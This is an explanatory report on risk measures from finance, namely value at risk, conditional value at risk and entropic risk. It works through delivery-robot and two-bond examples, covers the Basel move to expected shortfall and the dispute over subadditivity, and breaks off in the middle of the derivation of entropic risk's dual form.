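# Risk measures from finance as tools for controlling rare failures in machine learning

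## What do risk measures add to the average?

A risk measure is a function that takes the possible sizes of a loss and their probabilities and returns a single number. The average is one such function, but the term usually refers to functions that give bad outcomes more weight than the average does. Banks use them to set the capital they hold against heavy trading losses. The framework developed in the finance literature, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes it as now widely integrated into work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the consequences.

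Risk measures are appealing in machine learning for systems that nearly always do well but occasionally fail with serious consequences. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, starts with a rescue robot that must choose between a planned route, where it may get stuck, and a detour, which delays help to the victims. An engineer who plans for the average will accept routes that occasionally end the mission, while planning for the worst case may leave no acceptable path through the rubble. Risk measures let the engineer choose a level of caution between these two.

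### Losses, policies and episodes

The loss from one run of a system, such as minutes of delay, money or damage, is a random quantity $X$. Its *distribution* gives the probability of each possible size. A *quantile* is a cut-off in that distribution. For instance, the 95 percent quantile is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. The outcomes beyond a high quantile form the *tail*.

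In reinforcement learning, the loss builds up over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent is in some *state* (for a robot, its position and sensor readings), picks an *action*, and receives a reward and a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state. An *episode* is one complete run, ending when the agent reaches a final state, such as a collision in simulated navigation (*Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2022). The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. For tasks without an end, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. A reward is a negative loss, so $X$ is the return with its sign flipped.

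The same policy can produce a different $X$ every time, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two distributions, which requires a rule for ranking them. The standard rule is to rank them by their averages. Murphy states the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, which is the same as minimizing the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[X]$. Training an image classifier has the same form, except that the average is over examples instead of episodes.

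### Two policies

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies, and its loss is its delay in minutes. Policy A takes a longer route and always has a loss of 10. Policy B cuts across a yard. It arrives on time with probability 0.99, for a loss of 0, and gets stuck with probability 0.01, for a loss of 500.

B's average loss is $0.01 \times 500 = 5$, half of A's. Standard training would settle on B.

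*Value at risk* (VaR) is a quantile of the loss. Fix a tail level $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes under consideration. Then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf\{z : P(X \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\},$$

the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, A has a VaR of 10. B has a VaR of 0, since its loss is 0 with probability 0.99, which is already more than 0.95. VaR thus favours B even more strongly than the average does, and it would go on doing so if the robot lost five million minutes in the yard instead of 500.

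Value at risk (VaR) can miss rare, large losses. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives the example of "protection seller" portfolios, which almost always earn a little but very rarely lose a great deal. If the insured event has a probability below 5 percent, the 5 percent VaR of such a portfolio is negative, as though the portfolio carried no risk. The paper also explains that the 5 percent VaR is the least one can lose in the worst 5 percent of cases, though it is often described as the most.

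*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) replaces that least loss with the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

The integral runs over all the quantiles in the tail. For B, $\text{VaR}_u$ is 500 for every $u$ below 0.01 and 0 from there on, so the integral up to 0.05 is 5, and dividing by 0.05 gives 100. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) motivates the definition by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst ones, which gives the same figure. In 1,000 typical runs of B, the robot gets stuck 10 times. The worst 50 runs are those 10 plus 40 harmless ones, and their average is $(10 \times 500 + 40 \times 0)/50 = 100$. A's CVaR is 10, so the order of the two policies has reversed.

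Shorter definitions of CVaR can disagree with the formula above when the distribution is not continuous. Akella and colleagues offer, as an intuitive version, the average loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. For B the VaR is 0 and every outcome is at least 0, so this definition gives the plain average, 5. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines the measure in its market-risk terminology as the average of losses exceeding the VaR, which, read literally, gives 500 for B. Both definitions match the formula for continuous distributions, but in B, as in any finite batch of recorded episodes, single values carry positive probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) treated this case in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* because models built on scenarios and finite samples are so common.

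The third measure works without a cut-off. *Entropic risk* passes every loss through an exponential, averages, and takes the logarithm to return to the original units:

$$\text{Ent}_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta X}\right], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

A larger $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. The formula tends to the average as $\theta$ goes to zero and to the worst possible loss as $\theta$ goes to infinity. A loss that is certain has an entropic risk equal to the loss itself, so A scores 10 at every $\theta$. B's score depends on the exponential of its one bad outcome. At $\theta = 0.001$ that exponential is $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6, and B's entropic risk is about 6.5. At $\theta = 0.01$ it is $e^{5}$, about 148, and B's entropic risk is about 90.6.

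| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 5 | B |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 10 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 10 | 100 | A |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.001$ | 10 | 6.5 | B |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.01$ | 10 | 90.6 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 500 | A |

The choice under entropic risk switches from B to A at a $\theta$ of roughly 0.0026, a value nobody would reach by thinking about robots and yards. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, acknowledge that the parameter is hard to set in practice and that practitioners often prefer VaR or CVaR. The right value also depends on the units. If the engineers record delays in tenths of a minute, A's loss becomes 100 and B's possible loss becomes 5,000. With $\theta$ left at 0.001, B's entropic risk is now about 906, so A becomes the better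 choice. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives the general rule that multiplying the range of rewards by some factor has the same effect on the choice of policy as multiplying the risk parameter by that factor, so a value of $\theta$ is close to meaningless without the scale of the losses.

CVaR has a parameter too, but it is easier to interpret. B's CVaR is $5/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ from 0.01 up to 1, so A has the lower CVaR at every level below one half. Choosing the worst 10 percent instead of the worst 5 percent therefore doesn't change the ranking, and neither does a change of units. Unlike VaR and entropic risk, CVaR also satisfies the four axioms that define coherence in finance.

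Over a thousand runs, A takes 10,000 minutes and B about 5,000, so an operator with a large fleet who can tolerate an occasional stuck robot should still choose B. But if the robot carries blood for transfusions, one delay of 500 minutes does far more harm than fifty delays of 10. Unlike the average, a risk measure lets a designer write that judgement about harm into the objective, though the judgement itself has to come from somewhere else.

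An older way to account for risk is to add a penalty for variance, an approach Akella and colleagues trace to Markowitz's model of financial portfolios. But variance counts unusually good outcomes the same way as bad ones. Suppose a policy loses 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and gains 490 in the last. Its average loss is 5 and its variance is 2,475, the same as B's, so both policies get the same variance penalty, although this one never loses more than 10. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 10, compared with 100 for B.

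### Signs and levels

From here on, $X$ is a loss, so higher values are worse, and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes counted as the worst, so $\alpha = 0.05$ means the worst 5 percent. Conventions vary between papers, so a reader comparing them has to convert.

Papers use different sign conventions for CVaR. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) treats the random variable as a cost and defines CVaR on the right tail. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a nearly identical definition for the left tail, where the low returns are. Marthe and colleagues note that replacing $X$ by $-X$ turns one definition into the other. In a paper that maximises rewards, policy A has a CVaR of $-10$ and policy B has a CVaR of $-100$, so A is better because its CVaR is higher.

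Papers also define the level differently. What is $\alpha = 0.05$ here is often the "95 percent level" in finance. *RASR* (2022), a paper on decision-making under several kinds of uncertainty, likewise defines CVaR at level $\beta$ as the average over the worst $1-\beta$ of outcomes. To tell which convention a paper uses, a reader can check the level at which CVaR equals the plain average. If it is 1, as in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the level is the share of worst outcomes included in the average. If it is 0, as in *RASR*, the level is the share left out.

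Entropic risk is the easiest of the three to misread because its sign convention varies between papers. Marthe and colleagues apply $e^{\beta X}$ to rewards, so a negative $\beta$ corresponds to caution, whereas *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* applies $e^{-\beta X}$ to rewards, so a positive $\beta$ does. The latter paper also uses the same name for the risk measure and its negative, which the agent maximises, and notes that this is common.

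CVaR has several other names. Banks prefer "expected shortfall", and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives "average value at risk", "tail value at risk" and "superquantile". The paper warns against reading too much into the word "conditional", which refers to a different object in some theories of multi-step decisions.

### Failures with a size and failures without

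How much a tail measure can add to the average depends on whether failures vary in size. A car may scrape a bollard or hit a pedestrian, and a trading program may lose a day's profit or the whole account. Other failures either happen or don't, such as a rocket failing to reach orbit.

Suppose every failure incurs the same loss $c$, success incurs none, and a policy fails with probability $p$. Its average loss is $pc$. Its CVaR is $pc/\alpha$ when $p$ is at most $\alpha$, and $c$ when $p$ is larger. Average loss and entropic risk rise with $p$, and CVaR rises until $p$ reaches $\alpha$, so none of them can reverse the ranking of two such policies by failure probability. CVaR can even lose information, because at $\alpha = 0.05$ a policy that fails in 6 percent of episodes and one that fails in 60 percent both have a CVaR of $c$.

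The natural measure of such failures is the failure probability itself. Marthe and colleagues discuss it as the *threshold probability*, the chance that the return falls below a level the user has chosen, and note that it is closely related to VaR. For a farmer, the threshold probability might be the chance of harvesting less than two tons. With VaR, the farmer would instead choose a probability, such as 90 percent, and find the harvest to count on with that confidence. Akella and colleagues observe that a failure probability is also the average of a variable that is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. Ordinary training can therefore optimize it directly, at least in principle.

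Policy B has this kind of all-or-nothing failure. CVaR reversed the ranking only because A has a routine cost to weigh against that failure. In effect, CVaR multiplied the penalty of 500 for getting stuck by 20. Keeping the average and raising that penalty to 10,000 would have given B the same score, which is the simplest argument for using a larger penalty instead of CVaR.

When the size of the loss varies, the probability of failure is no longer enough to determine the risk. If a stuck robot under B instead loses 100 minutes half the time and 900 the other half, the failure rate is still 1 percent and the average loss is still 5. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is also still 100, because CVaR averages the losses in the tail, and 100 and 900 average to the original 500. At $\alpha = 0.005$, however, the CVaR is 900 for the altered policy and 500 for the original, and at $\theta = 0.01$ entropic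 risk rises from about 91 to about 373. A tail level of 5 percent is thus too coarse to show how bad a one-in-a-hundred failure can get, while the 0.5 percent level depends on outcomes that occur once in 200 episodes.

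## Where did coherent risk measures come from?

Finance measured risk by variance for roughly four decades before it turned to quantiles. In 1952 Harry Markowitz defined the risk of a portfolio as the variance of its return. If $w_i$ is the share of the money in asset $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of assets $i$ and $j$ (how far they move together), that variance is

$$\sigma_p^2 = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}.$$

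An investor could use this formula to calculate the benefit of diversification. For instance, splitting money equally between two independent assets of equal variance gives half the variance of holding either one alone. Mitra (2009) notes in *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance* that Irving Fisher had suggested variance as a measure of economic risk in 1906, and that Markowitz gave equal credit for founding the field to A. D. Roy, who published a similar theory in 1952.

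Variance measures how widely returns spread, but bank managers want to know how much money their bank could lose. According to Mitra, JP Morgan introduced value at risk (VaR) in 1994, apparently to sum up the whole bank's risk in one figure.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed a capital requirement based on VaR in 1995 and adopted it in January 1996. Banks with approved models could calculate their own VaR over ten trading days at the 99 percent level, or $\alpha = 0.01$ in this report's notation.

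When losses follow a joint normal distribution, VaR treats risk much as Markowitz did. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) points out that VaR is then the average loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Like the standard deviation, it falls with diversification. One common method of computing VaR assumes this distribution. But losses on a bond that either pays in full or defaults are far from normal, and for such losses VaR can rise when an investor diversifies.

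### How much capital makes a position acceptable?

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties any sensible risk measure should have, instead of starting from particular formulas. They then checked VaR-style rules and the margin rules of exchanges and securities regulators against their list of properties.

The theory starts from a supervisor who decides which positions are acceptable. If a position is not acceptable, its owner can add cash until it is. The risk of the position is the smallest amount that suffices:

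$$\rho(X) = \inf\{m : X - m \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acceptable positions, and $X - m$ is the loss after the owner sets aside $m$ in cash. If $\rho(X)$ is negative, the owner could withdraw money and the position would still be acceptable. VaR corresponds to a supervisor who accepts any position whose probability of a loss is at most $\alpha$. CVaR corresponds to one who accepts any position whose average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is at most zero.

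Artzner and his co-authors called a measure *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$. A position that never does worse than another should not need more capital.
- *Translation invariance*: $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ for any constant $c$. A certain extra loss of 10 calls for exactly 10 more in capital, and 10 in cash reduces the requirement by 10.
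- *Positive homogeneity*: $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda > 0$. Ten times the same position needs ten times the capital, and a switch from dollars to cents changes nothing of substance.
- *Subadditivity*: $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. In the words of the 1999 paper, "a merger does not create extra risk". A bank can therefore give each trading desk a limit and know that the risk of the whole stays within the sum.

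Markowitz's measure, variance, does not meet all the conditions on this list. It doesn't change when a constant is added to the loss, so a certain loss of a million has the same variance as no loss at all. Using the average loss plus two standard deviations fixes this problem but violates monotonicity. For example, a free lottery ticket that wins 1,000 with probability 0.01 has an average loss of $-10$ and a standard deviation of about 99.5. Its owner would need about 189 in capital, even though the ticket is never worse than holding nothing, which requires no capital.

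He, Kou and Peng (2021) observe in *Risk Measures* that Peter Huber had already used the same axioms in statistics in 1981. The axioms also make sense for losses that are not money. For a delivery robot, translation invariance means that a fixed loading time of 10 minutes adds 10 minutes to the risk of every route. Subadditivity lets an operator calculate an upper limit on the risk of a fleet by adding up the risks of the individual robots.

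### Two bonds

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but fails subadditivity. Let $\alpha = 0.05$, and suppose two bonds default independently, each losing 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise losing nothing.

A single bond loses nothing with probability 0.96, which is above 0.95, so its VaR is 0. Both bonds in the pair survive with probability $0.96^2 = 0.9216$, so the probability of at least one default is 0.0784. This exceeds 0.05, so the VaR of the pair is 100, even though the separate VaRs sum to 0.

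For one bond, the worst 5 percent of outcomes consists of the 4 percent in which the bond defaults and 1 percent in which nothing happens, so CVaR is $0.04 \times 100/0.05 = 80$. For the pair, both bonds default with probability 0.0016, for a loss of 200. The remaining 0.0484 of the tail contains single defaults, each with a loss of 100. The CVaR is

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2,$$

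well below the $80 + 80 = 160$ that subadditivity allows. An investor with money for two bonds can also put all of it into one issuer, which makes the comparison sharper.

| Position | VaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two bonds from the same issuer | 0 | 160 |
| One bond from each issuer | 100 | 103.2 |

Moving from one issuer to two cuts the chance of losing 200 from 4 percent to 0.16 percent but makes a loss of 100 more likely. CVaR falls by about a third, while VaR rises from 0 to 100. A bank that minimised VaR would therefore put everything into one issuer.

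Such a bank could also shrink its capital requirement by splitting itself up. With 100 independent bonds of this kind, its expected loss is 400 and its VaR is 700. If it places each bond in a separate subsidiary, every subsidiary has a VaR of 0 and the group holds no capital. Under CVaR, the same split would raise the capital requirement from about 853 for the pooled bonds to 8,000 across the subsidiaries.

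In the two-bond case, VaR violates subadditivity only when $\alpha$ is at least 0.04 and below 0.0784. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each bond has a VaR of 100, and so does the pair. Föllmer and Weber give a general way to construct a failure, using two events that each have a probability of at most $\alpha$ but whose union has a probability above $\alpha$. Bonds that fit this description exist for any level a regulator chooses.

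### CVaR and the convex measures

The axioms prompted a search for a replacement that kept the appeal of VaR. Mitra lists several candidates from those years, and CVaR became the most popular. Rockafellar and Uryasev helped its adoption in 2000 by showing how to find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR by linear programming, using a formula that turns the task into an ordinary minimisation. VaR, by contrast, can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio weights, so a search for the best portfolio may stop at a poor one.

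Acerbi and Tasche settled which definition of CVaR is coherent. The intuitive definition, which averages all losses at or above the VaR, is not. It gives 4 for each of the bonds above but $8/0.0784$, or about 102, for the pair, when subadditivity allows at most 8. This is a worse failure of subadditivity than many that critics had held against VaR. Acerbi and Tasche's quantile formula avoids this problem for every distribution with a finite average.

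Critics next objected to positive homogeneity. A trader can sell a thousand shares at the market price, but trying to sell ten million will push the price down, so a position ten thousand times as large can be more than ten thousand times as risky. Föllmer and Weber object that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however large a multiple of it the bank takes on.

Föllmer and Schied (2002) dropped the axiom, as did Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin in the same year and Heath in 2000, all independently. In place of homogeneity and subadditivity they required *convexity*:

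$$\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y) \le \lambda\rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Under a *convex risk measure*, the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the same weighted average of their risks, so diversification is still not penalized. Every coherent measure is convex, but under a convex measure risk may grow faster than the size of the position. Föllmer and Weber note that any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third, so a convex measure that is not positively homogeneous cannot be subadditive either.

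Entropic risk is the standard example. At $\theta = 0.01$, one of the bonds has an entropic risk of about 6.6. Two independent bonds have exactly twice that, about 13.3, because entropic risk adds up over independent losses. Two bonds from the same issuer have about 22.8. Concentration raises the measured risk, as it should, but doubling a position more than triples its risk. This sensitivity to scale is a nuisance to an engineer, but it gives a bank a rough way to represent illiquidity.

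### From VaR to expected shortfall in the Basel rules

VaR stayed in the Basel rules for two decades after the 1999 paper. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned out to hold too little capital against trading losses, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Turner Review, a 2009 British inquiry, blamed an excessive reliance on a single probability model fitted to past observations, as Föllmer and Weber relate. The Basel Committee's first fix kept VaR and added a "stressed" version, computed from periods of financial turmoil.

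The larger change came in January 2016 with a new market-risk standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which the Committee revised in January 2019. For banks that use their own models, the standard replaces VaR at the 99 percent level with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent, which is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.025$. The Committee's reason was that VaR does not capture tail risk.

The 97.5 percent level makes sense when compared with the old rule, because the two require almost the same capital if a bank's losses are normally distributed with an average of zero. VaR at 99 percent is then 2.33 standard deviations, and expected shortfall at 97.5 percent is 2.34. The gap widens when the tail is heavier. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve in which extreme losses are far more common, VaR is 4.54 in that distribution's own units and expected shortfall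 is 5.04, about 11 percent higher.

Adoption has been slow. Canada and Japan had implemented the standard by mid-2024, but as of late 2026 it does not yet determine capital requirements in the EU, the UK or the US. The EU first introduced it as a reporting requirement, then postponed the binding version twice, to 1 January 2027. On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary relief, including an optional multiplier that affected banks can use to offset increases in their capital requirements. The relief would run for three years from January 2027, provided that neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects, according to *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

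The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) brings in most of the Basel package on 1 January 2027 but delays the rules on internal models for market risk, which include expected shortfall, until 1 January 2028. On 19 June 2026, the regulator opened a consultation on adjusting those rules, as Regulation Tomorrow reports in *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026).

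The US is furthest behind. On 19 March 2026, three agencies proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall that "better accounts for tail risk" (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The comment period ran until 18 June, and late in the year the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

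The delays have more to do with competition between financial centres than with the choice of risk measure. The European Commission says its relief is needed so that EU banks can compete on equal terms with banks elsewhere. It also notes that very few banks worldwide have adopted the new internal models. Banks without them use a standardised formula with weights set by regulators, so even after full adoption of the rules, many banks' capital would not depend on their own estimates of expected shortfall.

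### The dispute over subadditivity

Some statisticians think the Committee chose the wrong replacement. Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013) argued that a measure used in regulation must be *robust*, meaning that small changes in the data or the model should produce only small changes in the capital requirement. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) had proved that CVaR fails a classical definition of robustness, while VaR meets it whenever the relevant quantile is unique. He et al. review the results, though two of them, Kou and Peng, are parties to the dispute.

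Corrupted data can distort CVaR more easily than VaR. Suppose a bank estimates its risk from 1,000 days of trading at $\alpha = 0.05$, and a clerk accidentally adds 1,000,000 to the loss on one of the 50 worst days. The estimated CVaR rises by $1{,}000{,}000/50 = 20{,}000$, and there is no limit to how far a larger error could raise it. The estimated VaR does not change, because it depends only on where the worst 50 days begin. In large samples, a bank would have to corrupt about 5 percent of the records to move its VaR arbitrarily far. Kou and his co-authors proved that every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss shares CVaR's weakness, because subadditivity forces it to give larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones.

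Estimates of expected shortfall depend as much on the model as on the data. Heyde and Kou (2004) found that 5,000 daily observations, about 20 years of trading, are barely enough to distinguish a tail that shrinks exponentially from one that shrinks as a power of the loss. Two banks with identical portfolios could therefore use different approved models and get quite different expected shortfalls. A bank could also choose the model that gives the lower figure.

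He and colleagues recommend *median shortfall*, the median of the worst share $\alpha$ of losses instead of their average. It equals VaR at $\alpha/2$. For the two bonds at $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 100 for each bond and 100 for the pair, so the anomaly disappears. But the anomaly returns if each bond defaults with probability 0.02, because median shortfall is then 0 for each bond and 100 for the pair.

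They also dispute that CVaR reflects losses much further into the tail. In their example, a rare loss grows while its probability shrinks in proportion, and CVaR stays the same. The example is correct, but CVaR does rise if the loss grows and its probability does not shrink, as for a bank that sells insurance against rare disasters. Median shortfall does not change in that case, as long as the loss lies beyond the median of the tail.

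Defenders of CVaR have also responded to criticism of its robustness. Föllmer and Weber emphasise that convex measures are sensitive to the tail by design. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2014) replaced the yes-or-no definition of robustness with a scale on which more robust measures score higher. VaR scores infinity and convex measures score between 0 and 1. CVaR scores 1, the highest score possible for a convex measure.

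Embrechts and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion. A bank often knows the distribution of each position fairly well but not how the positions move together, and they found that CVaR is robust to that kind of uncertainty while VaR is not. In reply, He and colleagues argue that the counterexample works only at levels where the quantile jumps, and a continuous distribution has no such levels. The reply is mathematically sound but less reassuring for bondholders. If the estimated default probability of a single bond moves from 4.9 to 5.1 percent, its VaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ jumps from 0 to 100, while its CVaR goes from 98 to 100.

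Part of the case against subadditivity concerns how often VaR violates it. The 1999 paper gave its own example of VaR penalising diversification at the 95 percent level. He and colleagues recalculated it at 99 percent and got the opposite result, with a VaR of 20,800 for the diversified portfolio and 1,000,000 for the undiversified one. They also cite Daníelsson and colleagues (2013), who proved that VaR is subadditive far enough out in the tail for a wide class of heavy-tailed returns. VaR can fail to be subadditive when tails are so heavy that the average loss is infinite, but diversification may then actually increase risk. These results work well for shares and currencies, but they do not cover the two bonds, whose losses cannot exceed 100 each. Regulators have to deal with banks that can seek out such positions deliberately.

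The critics also argue that mergers can do harm. A subsidiary can go bankrupt without bankrupting its parent, and He and colleagues suggest that Barings Bank would have survived 1995 if its Singapore unit had been a separate company. Bankruptcy limits the owners' loss, but the subsidiary's creditors bear the rest, and capital rules exist to protect creditors. But a subadditive measure does give banks a reason to merge, and the critics are right that this can produce banks that are too big to fail.

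A more awkward objection to CVaR is that a bank's surplus when there is no default can offset the losses its creditors face when there is one. If the bank holds one of the bonds again with the required 80 in cash, a default leaves a loss of 20 uncovered, and no default leaves a surplus of 80. The worst 5 percent of outcomes contains four parts default and one part surplus, and $4 \times 20 - 1 \times 80 = 0$, so the position just passes. If shareholders can withdraw the surplus whenever there is no default, the creditors face the same uncovered loss with the same probability, yet the CVaR rises to 16 and the position fails. Koch-Medina and co-authors (2015) identified this dependence on the surplus, which VaR does not have.

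Föllmer and Weber conclude that no measure based on the loss distribution has every desirable property, and that anyone who insists on robustness in the classical sense has to give up convexity. How much this trade-off matters depends on the user. The argument by He and colleagues covers only measures that a regulator imposes on many banks, and they accept that a measure unsuited to regulation may still serve a firm's internal decisions. An engineer who trains a robot is closer to the internal case, because the engineer has no capital requirement to reduce by picking a convenient model. But a single faulty record can still distort the result, because at $\alpha = 0.05$ the CVaR of 1,000 episodes is an average of only the worst 50.

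## How do CVaR and entropic risk weigh bad outcomes?

CVaR averages the worst share $\alpha$ of losses, so a direct calculation must first find the VaR, where that share begins. During training the VaR moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that doesn't need it:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

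$\eta$ is a threshold, and $(X-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss $X$ exceeds it, or zero if the loss is below $\eta$.

### Why the best threshold is the VaR

Raising $\eta$ by one minute adds a minute to the first term. It also takes a minute of overshoot away from every outcome above $\eta$, which lowers the second term by $P(X>\eta)/\alpha$. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

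$$1 - \frac{P(X>\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

As long as the loss exceeds the threshold with probability greater than $\alpha$, the slope is negative, so raising the threshold lowers the objective. The objective stops falling at the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, which is the definition of VaR.

When the threshold is the VaR, only outcomes in the worst share $\alpha$ can exceed it. Dividing the average overshoot across all outcomes by $\alpha$ gives the average overshoot within that share, and adding the VaR gives the average loss there, which is the CVaR.

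For policy B, which loses 500 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, the expression at $\alpha = 0.05$ is

$$\eta + \frac{0.01\,(500-\eta)}{0.05} = 100 + 0.8\,\eta$$

for thresholds between 0 and 500. Below zero it equals $100 - 19\eta$, which rises as $\eta$ becomes more negative. The minimum is 100, at B's VaR of 0. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the expression equals 500 for every threshold from 0 to 500, and the VaR is the lowest of these tied values.

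The 1999 proof assumes a loss distribution without jumps, so it does not cover B. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) describes the later fix, which splits the probability of a loss equal to the VaR so that the tail has probability exactly $\alpha$.

The formula also lets a designer minimise over the policy and the threshold $\eta$ together. Rockafellar and Uryasev tried this on a portfolio of Japanese shares and options whose CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ was about 2.02 million. Adjusting the best single position reduced the CVaR to about 364,000, and adjusting four positions at once reduced it to about 37,000.

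Portfolio losses are convex in the positions, so this joint search has no misleading local minima. A search over policies A and B can have them. At $\eta = 0$, policy A, which always loses 10, scores $10/0.05 = 200$, while B scores 100, so B looks better. Since 0 is also the best threshold for B, a program that alternates between improving the policy and improving the threshold would stay with B, even though A scores only 10 at its own best threshold.

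### The adversary behind CVaR

CVaR has a second form that keeps the losses fixed and changes their probabilities. Imagine an adversary who replaces the probabilities $P$ with others, $Q$, to make the average loss as high as possible. For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] : Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every outcome } \omega\right\}.$$

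At $\alpha = 0.05$ the largest factor is 20, so the adversary raises B's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.20. The average loss becomes $0.20 \times 500 = 100$.

A short calculation connects the two forms. For any permitted $Q$ and any threshold $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[X-\eta] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(X-\eta)_+\big] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\eta)_+\big].$$

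The last step uses the cap on $Q$. So no permitted change of probabilities can raise the average above the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, whatever the threshold. The adversary reaches the minimum of that expression by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by the full factor until the new probabilities add up to 1.

Every measure that satisfies the four axioms of coherence is the highest average loss over some convex set of altered probabilities. Finance texts call this the *dual representation*. A larger set makes the measure more cautious. The plain average corresponds to a set that contains only $P$, and the worst case to a set that contains every distribution.

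Rockafellar notes that VaR has no representation of this kind. The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation has one only if the adversary may use negative probabilities. With two standard deviations, for instance, the free lottery ticket had a risk of about 189, which an adversary could produce only by setting the probability of winning 1,000 to about $-0.189$.

Rockafellar's tutorial uses $\alpha$ for the confidence level, such as 0.95, but prints the cap for CVaR as $1/\alpha$ when it should be $1/(1-\alpha)$ under that convention. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives the cap in terms of the tail share, as this section does.

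### Entropic risk puts a price on reweighting

Entropic risk allows the adversary any change of probabilities but charges for it. The charge depends on the *relative entropy*, or *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, of the new probabilities from the old:

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_\omega Q(\omega)\log\frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. Raising B's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.20 gives a divergence of 0.43, and making failure certain gives $\log 100$, about 4.6. Entropic risk is the most the adversary can gain after paying $1/\theta$ per unit of divergence:

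$$\text{Ent}_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big] = \max_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}.$$

The best choice, $Q^*$, multiplies each probability by $e^{\theta X}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any other $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \text{Ent}_\theta(X) - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

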